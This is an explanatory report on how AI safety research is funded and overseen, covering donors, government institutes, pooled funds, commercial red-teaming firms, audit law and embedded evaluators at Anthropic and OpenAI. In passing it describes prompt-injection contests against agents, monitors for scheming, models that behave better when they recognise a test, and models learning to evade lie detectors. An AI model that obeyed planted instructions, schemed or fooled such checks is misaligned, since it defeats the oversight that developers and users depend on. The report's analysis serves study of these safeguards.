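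New donors may not reduce this influence much. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main channels for the new AI wealth. If Anthropic's founders follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the field will have more donors, but many of the same people will choose the grants.

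Coefficient Giving has two main safeguards against conflicts of interest. It forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and under an October 2026 policy it donates its own shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, although grants will remain its main way of giving.

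The policy is stronger than disclosing the shares, but Coefficient Giving might still benefit from them indirectly. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), and gave it $212 million in August. Coefficient Giving will have more money for other causes if the shares rise and it reduces its later cash grants to the charity. It can prevent this by ignoring the value of the shares when it decides how much cash to give. The policy also doesn't address a programme officer's preference for one theory of AI risk over another, which probably influences what researchers study more than any shareholding does.

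## Government money and pooled funds

Government funding for AI safety research does not rise and fall with AI share prices, but it depends on budgets that politicians can change. A government can employ safety researchers at its own institute or give grants to researchers elsewhere. Institute staff can handle secret information and test a model at short notice, but they have to accept government pay. Grants reach mathematicians and economists who would never join the civil service, but each round needs published rules, a deadline and a panel of reviewers. Some governments also put money into a shared pool with foundations and AI companies.

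### Britain's own researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and studies ways to make them safer. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. In its research plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT said it aimed to maintain current operations, but with inflation at 2.5%, £60 million in the last of those four years would buy only what about £56 million buys in the first.

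DSIT also reserved the right to take money from programmes that underspent or fell short of its expectations. An institute could therefore lose part of its budget just because it had trouble recruiting.

Public-sector pay makes recruiting hard. In 2025 most of AISI's offers to technical staff were between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. By Epoch AI's figures, the top of that range is about a fifth of ordinary pay at a frontier company. AISI can also offer early access to leading models and a say in government policy. In its last annual report, DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff at AISI, who had tested more than 30 models.

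In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This would raise the institute's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. The money was part of a package of around £600 million, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

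The Canadian government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget.

### Who chooses the Alignment Project's grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project. The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from the British and Canadian governments, foundations, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and others. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined later, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of that, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund's total is about $36 million, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Redwood Research.

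AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

The grants brought in people from well outside the usual AI safety organisations. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and whether it helps to make a system forget some of what it has learned about a user. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training procedure whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training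 will produce.

Recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for running companies' models over the internet, and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits when the project began. Split equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, roughly a third of the cost of one careful comparison of AI agents.

In its account of the selection, AISI does not say whether the contributing companies have a vote or veto, or how reviewers handle conflicts of interest. Even without a vote or veto, the companies could influence the work indirectly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, among the project's advisers. Researchers who rely on a company's credits can study only the models it offers, usually without seeing the weights. A company that dislikes the results can also decline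 to fund the next round.

One grant suggests that the companies' influence is limited. It went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is designing an AI system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. Several companies in the pool make money from agents, so their contributions are helping to develop an alternative to their own products.

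The AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second round of the programme would open in the summer of 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out had written full proposals and now have no second round to enter. Neither do grantees whose early results justify a bigger study.

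### American grants for national security

The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Congress gave it $10 million the following year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

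CAISI now works with the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a grant programme called AI Forge. The programme pays for university research on interpretability, on keeping capable AI systems under control, and on protecting them from attack. DARPA (2026) argues, much as Nelson and Arrow would have, that private industry underfunds some problems, such as supervising AI that acts faster than people can follow, because they have no immediate commercial payoff.

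Universities pitch projects, and a Governing Council picks the winners, according to GovSignals, which hosts the programme's website. Riverside Research, a nonprofit contractor, then negotiates a subcontract with each university. The researchers have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council. In June 2026 DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade. The second cycle closed to new proposals on 6 November, and Manifund puts its awards at about $1.5 million.

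An award of $1.5 million is large for a university group, but it lasts only a year. If the university adds 55% to the research costs for buildings and administration, the researchers get about $970,000. A team that takes six months to hire people has only six months left for research, so the awards suit groups that already have staff and a method ready to test. They are a poor fit for doctoral students, whose degrees take several years.

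Only American universities can apply. The government sponsors include the Air Force and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Like everyone else, these sponsors need AI that works reliably under attack, but they have less reason to pay for research into whether armed forces should use AI agents at all.

### Pools run by companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Later that year they set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. A pool like this addresses the free-rider problem, because each company pays only part of the cost of research that helps all of them. But the fund raised only a little over $10 million in total, about what Anthropic took in every 80 minutes at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

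The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers they paid. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The fund's latest round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to the agents' internal workings. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new grants in 2026.

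Google DeepMind joined a newer call for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when many AI agents interact. The other funders are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government research agency ARIA, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, so two of the five funders are part of Google. Multi-agent safety suits joint funding because the agents may belong to different companies, none of which can study the whole system alone.

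| Fund | Who pays | Size of grants | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, foundations and companies | £50,000 to £1M | Closed, with a similar round in 2026 unlikely |
| AI Forge | US government | About $1.5M for one year | Second cycle under way |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropists | About $450,000 on average in the latest round | Apparently winding down |
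| Multi-agent safety call | Google DeepMind, Google.org, two nonprofits and ARIA | Up to $1M over one to two years, $10M in total | Closed in August, with no winners announced |

A company that sets up a fund alone can write its commercial interests into the fund's rules. Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Small start-ups can apply unless they sell AI training data, a condition that excludes Mercor's competitors.

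### What donated computing is worth

In October 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of the $50 million a year will go to the wider research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and to laboratories led by Oxford and University College London, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). By mid-October Nvidia had not yet named the British cloud companies that will supply the computing power or settled terms with them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

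A gift of computing time or model credits may cost the donor less than its stated value. A cloud company gives up little by lending chips that would otherwise sit idle, and an AI developer can value model credits at the price it charges customers instead of what it pays to run the model.

The gift may also be worth less to its recipients than its stated value. For example, a group with a budget of $2.5 million a year can afford five researchers if each costs $300,000 in pay and overheads and uses $200,000 of computing. The table compares what this group could do with a yearly gift of $3 million in cash or in computing.

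| Gift | Researchers it can afford | Computing they use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $1M |
| $3M in cash | 11 | $2.2M |
| $3M in computing | 8 | $1.6M |

The donated computing lets the group stop buying its own and spend its whole budget on people, but $1.4 million of the gift goes unused. The group could have afforded the same eight researchers with an extra $1.5 million in cash, so the gift is worth half its stated value to them. If the group's other grants did not allow it to move money from computing to salaries, it could not hire anyone new.

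A university department whose researchers already have salaries but no computing budget is in a much better position, because donated chips may let them run an experiment they otherwise couldn't. Researchers who direct AI agents can also use more computing each. If each of the eight used $375,000 worth a year, none would be wasted.

Nvidia's gift of $50 million a year would supply 250 researchers at $200,000 each. Their pay and overheads would cost another $75 million a year, nearly as much as AISI's £60 million budget. British universities already employ some suitable researchers, but the gift will do much less for safety research if nobody pays for more of them.

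### Independence from companies and from ministers

AISI can publish a damaging finding about OpenAI's models without losing income, whereas the same finding could reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares. Public budgets are also easier to inspect. DSIT published AISI's allocation four years ahead, while the best public figure for Anthropic's safety spending covers one week. Public money is therefore the strongest option for work that could hurt an AI company commercially.

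It gives much weaker protection against politicians. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also dropped bias and free speech from the institute's remit in favour of cybersecurity and crime, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT and moved responsibility for working with AISI to the Cabinet Office, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. Three months later it still promised the institute the extra £120 million. These changes benefited researchers studying cyberattacks but not those studying biased models.

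Governments also want things from the companies they examine. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The October package that announced these credits also increased the budget of AISI, which tests both companies' models. Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the Budget's combined total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. This doesn't prove that ministers have softened AISI's work, but relying on donated credits gives a government more to lose from a dispute with the companies that donate them.

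AISI also needs the companies' cooperation to do its tests. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan likened the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors to oversee thousands of mills, and promised to legislate wherever necessary. The factory inspectors had a legal right to enter any working mill, whereas AISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with the companies that make them.

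## Selling audits, tests and safety software

Safety researchers can also sell their work. Some test models for AI companies, and others make software for businesses that use AI. Sales can support a team without grants or government money, but only for work that solves a problem customers want solved. Many firms that sell this work also raise venture capital, which is money investors provide in exchange for shares in young companies they expect to grow quickly.

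### Tests for AI companies

Gray Swan, a company that grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, finds weaknesses in AI models by attacking them. In October 2026 it launched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Contestants hide instructions in a web page or forum post and try to make an AI agent obey them. AI companies have reason to pay for this because few customers will trust an agent with their email if a stranger can take control of it.

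Gray Swan also runs private tests, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. Participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public may never learn what they find. An AI company pays for these tests to find flaws it can fix and to show that it looked for them. It has much less reason to pay for a study that might show its whole approach to training is unsafe.

Companies may also buy tests too late. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

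### Software for businesses that use AI

Gray Swan sells two products to companies that use AI agents, a far larger group than those that build frontier models. Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour while an agent is working, and Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses. According to the company's announcement by Link (2026), *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, its contests have produced more than a million records of attacks, which it uses to train both products. The prize money from AI companies therefore also helps Gray Swan improve software it sells to others.

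These customers pay for protection against harm they could suffer this year, such as an agent leaking confidential files. They have little reason to fund research on whether much more capable models will hide their goals. But some work serves both purposes. A monitor that catches a coding agent deleting the wrong files might also catch one sabotaging its task.

Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, has found commercial uses for interpretability. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports halving a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using information about the model's internal workings during training. The company also examined a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that releases open models, described how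 Goodfire had traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

Customers may pay for interpretability work that fixes a model or leads to a medical discovery. They are unlikely to pay for a complete explanation of a model that already works well enough, even though that explanation might reveal a danger nobody had thought to look for.

### What investors expect

Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Gray Swan raised $40 million in May. In September, HiddenLayer raised $100 million for software that protects businesses' AI systems, including coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). The three companies raised $290 million in total, more than Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give to AI resilience in 2026, but they can spend it on sales staff and product development as well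 as research.

Venture investors usually need a few very large successes to make up for many failures. Suppose an investor pays $40 million for a fifth of a testing company and hopes for a tenfold return. The company must then become worth $2 billion. If buyers value it at ten times its yearly sales, it needs to sell $200 million a year. Ten frontier AI companies each paying $5 million a year for tests would provide only a quarter of that, so the company has to sell to ordinary businesses too.

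Gray Swan's investors are betting that these businesses will buy. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* argues that most agents will stay confined to small projects until companies can secure them. Madrona co-led the May investment, so it has a financial interest in that forecast. Gray Swan had just over 20 customers at the time, including AI companies.

Investors can also make money by selling the start-up. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A sale could give Goodfire's researchers better access to OpenAI's models, but other AI companies might stop working with them. It could also make money for OpenAI's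 competitor Anthropic, which Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists as an investor.

### Apollo Research and freedom from donors

Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles legal and financial matters for other projects. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it would struggle as a nonprofit to meet the fast-growing demand for its tests and research. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it. Its first products monitor and control coding agents.

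Founders who take this route can argue that revenue frees them from donors. A company with a profitable product can hire people without waiting five months for a grant decision, and it can survive if a foundation changes its priorities. But it still needs donors for work that customers will not buy. In its announcement, Apollo makes a narrower argument about growth and says that philanthropy will continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

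A company can also become dependent on its customers. If a testing firm gets 60% of its revenue from one AI company and 20% from each of two others, its effective number of customers is about 2.3, by the same formula as for funders. Losing the largest customer would probably force it to lay off staff. A nonprofit with one dominant donor faces a similar risk, but it usually isn't testing that donor.

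Apollo has tried to protect its mission from investors by reserving two board seats, the third and the sixth, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats when Apollo announced the change, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, took the first mission seat. He can object to a decision, but the other two directors can outvote him. On a board of six, mission directors would hold only a third of the seats, whereas Anthropic's trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's board.

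### Whether products crowd out long research

The main objection to selling safety products is that the work takes people away from research that may need years to produce a result. A customer whose monitor stops working needs help immediately, while a study of how scheming develops can be postponed repeatedly. Apollo has set up a separate product team, which should protect its researchers from some of these interruptions, though their budget could still shrink if the product loses money.

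Goodfire still does basic research. In October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word post arguing that neural networks may be easier to understand than most researchers think. One of his examples was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects a V shape found in both, though its behavior had looked like evidence that the network mixes unrelated ideas.

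Other researchers doubted that his findings would help much with today's models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Still, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Basic research can therefore make a start-up more attractive to a buyer even if no customer ordered it. Goodfire has plenty of investors' money for now, so its case does not show what a company would cut if sales fell short.

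Turning research into products may also change what it is useful for. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a debate over whether using interpretability to train models makes it less reliable as an independent safety check. For example, a developer might reward a model whenever a detector that reads its internal activity finds no signs of lying. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to lie in a way the detector misses. The developer can check which has happened with a second detector that isn't used in training, but customers who want fewer false answers may not pay for that check.

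### Demand created by law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers, under a law called SB 315. The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

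The Illinois law creates demand for compliance audits. Auditors must check whether the developer has met its obligations and assess its internal controls for doing so, as Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For example, they can check whether a company published its assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. This requires reading records carefully and interviewing staff, which an accounting firm might do as well as a safety laboratory. A developer can comply with the law without paying anyone to invent a better test for scheming.

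Fines alone give the largest developers little reason to buy a thorough audit. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An unfavorable audit could do more damage than a fine by alarming customers and investors, if they can read it.

The federal government has created demand sooner, though without a legal requirement. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing exactly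 what the auditors should check.

### The Gujarat experiment

Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Auditors may also have other ties to the companies they examine. Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan, has served on the board of OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer.

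The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors invented some of the readings.

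*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the second group's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

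| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more when their readings were closer to the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

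False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

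The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not be enough, because a better-paid auditor could still invent the readings. Re-checks would be less effective if plants chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business.

### What could carry over to AI audits

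A central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois could charge each large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. The fee would have to cover thorough work, including repeated tests of AI agents. If the state set it too low, auditors would again have a reason to skip tests.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and many of them already work with its developer. An assigned auditor might still go easy on a company it hoped to sell software to later. A regulator could forbid auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, as American law partly does for financial auditors. But a firm like Gray Swan might then give up auditing to keep its customers.

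Re-checks would work for only part of an AI audit. A second team could confirm that a company ran the tests it had promised, or repeat an attack on a saved copy of the audited model. In the Gujarat pollution audits, both teams measured the same pollutants at the same place and compared them with a legal limit. But there is no agreed unit for how likely a model is to deceive its developer, so two competent teams could honestly reach different answers. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, which would fool both teams.

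For the same reason, a regulator could not pay auditors according to how accurately they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, but it could test them with known flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether an inspector reports it. A regulator could have a laboratory train a hidden goal into a model. It could then give the model to several auditors and pay more to those who found the goal. This would reward skill as well as honesty, although an artificial flaw might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

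Accurate audits would also need someone to act on them. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. SB 315's fines are a much weaker threat to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Donors are trying another way to stop audited companies from choosing and paying their own examiners. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies examine each other under independent supervision, according to Manifund. Inspectors would look for security risks before a model's release, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment. Staff from a rival company would know where to look and would not depend on the inspected company for business. But the inspected company would have to let a competitor near its most valuable secrets, and two companies that inspected each other might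 both be lenient.

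## How independent nonprofits guard their independence

A nonprofit that never sells an audit can still depend on the AI companies it studies. Money is the most obvious tie, but the nonprofit may also need a company's unreleased models, or free computing power to test them. Its staff may also hope to work for the company. An evaluator who plans to apply to Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid offending people there, even if neither she nor her employer has ever taken its money.

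Removing one kind of dependence often leaves others. Researchers who study only models that anyone can download need no company's permission, but a single donor may pay all their salaries. A testing group with twenty donors could survive losing any one of them, but it could have nothing to test if one company revoked its access.

### METR's donors and free tokens

METR has protected itself better against financial dependence than against other kinds of dependence. Most of its income comes from donations, and its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR says its supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract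 to advise the European AI Office.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" extend the ban to money that Anthropic's staff have routed through donor-advised funds.

The rule does not mention outside investors in Anthropic, such as Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. METR receives money from Schmidt Sciences and through recommendations by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Neither man runs Anthropic, so this funding is a weaker tie to the company than a gift from one of its founders would be.

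METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. In a progress report, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. If a team with that much cash lost free tokens that would otherwise cost $2 million, it would have to spend 40% of its cash to run the same tests. It could not buy tokens for an unreleased model.

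### What governance rules can and cannot do

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board usually has the final say. The directors can dismiss a chief executive who softens a report to please a company, and they can refuse an agreement with bad terms, but only if they know what happened. METR (2026) says its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would share less without such precautions, but the secrecy also makes it harder for colleagues to notice that a report has left something out.

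A gift acceptance policy states in advance whose money an organisation will refuse. It is most useful when a large offer arrives as the organisation is running out of cash, because staff do not have to decide on a principle under pressure. A policy that covers only cash does not apply to free tokens, office space or borrowed equipment.

Disclosure lets readers look for conflicts of interest. METR's page names donors but not amounts, however, so outsiders cannot calculate how concentrated its funding is. Disclosure can also make biased advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those whose pay rose with higher guesses suggested about $20 when the conflict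 was secret and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the difference. Guessing the value of coins is very different from evaluating AI, but the result is a reason to remove a conflict where possible instead of only disclosing it.

An organisation can also limit how much of its income comes from any one funder. If it raises R from everyone else and allows no funder more than a share c of the total, the largest gift it can accept is

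cR / (1 − c)

A nonprofit that limits each funder to 25% of its total funding and has $6 million from other donors can accept at most $2 million from one funder. If that funder offers $10 million, the nonprofit must turn down $8 million, which is hard to justify when urgent work needs the money. American tax law has a milder version of this limit. One common test for a publicly supported charity requires at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public, and counts gifts from any one individual towards that third only up to 2% of total support. The test generally counts grants from other public charities in full, so a charity may pass it while depending on a wealthy donor who gives through an intermediary.

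Cash reserves give a nonprofit time to replace a funder whose conditions it rejects. A group that spends $10 million a year and has $5 million in the bank can keep paying everyone for six months while it looks for another funder. It usually has to build the reserve from general support, which it can spend as it chooses, because a project grant must be spent on the project. A reserve can't restore access to a company's models if the company cancels it, so the most valuable protection for an evaluator that depends on access is a written right to publish.

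### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. Whether it meets the operational part is more doubtful, because the team works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its tokens.

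Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR had previously worked under much worse terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to block the review entirely and to remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions. They based the review on a single internal document.

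For METR's next, much deeper investigation, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

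METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's team found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the team's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on those redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

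Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review, over which it had a veto, but removed most of the best evidence from the later one, over which it had no veto. This may reflect how much each group had seen rather than a change in Anthropic's openness. The earlier reviewers had seen one document, while the later team had seen how Anthropic trains its models, and a company can lose more from publication when outsiders have seen more. Even narrow redactions can together cover most of the evidence.

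The public then has to trust METR's judgement instead of its data, so METR's independence matters more. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis without seeing the figures behind it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

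### OpenAI's four agreements

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays, and each agreement also has its own scope and conditions.

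| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or separate evidence, to publish what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
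| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under its condition, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories. Employees may be less willing to talk since OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October.

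Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the people Transluce sends, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That record will help readers tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and did not find it, or had no chance to look.

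The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit, because a company's most capable models may be unreleased. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can also take disputes over access and redactions to the committee. The committee can stop a release based on these findings, but the Foundation has its own financial conflict of interest because it holds a large stake in OpenAI.

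*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. It is harder to defend for evidence that a training method makes models deceptive, because OpenAI might release a model trained that way before the public hears about it. A fixed deadline for publication would reduce this danger.

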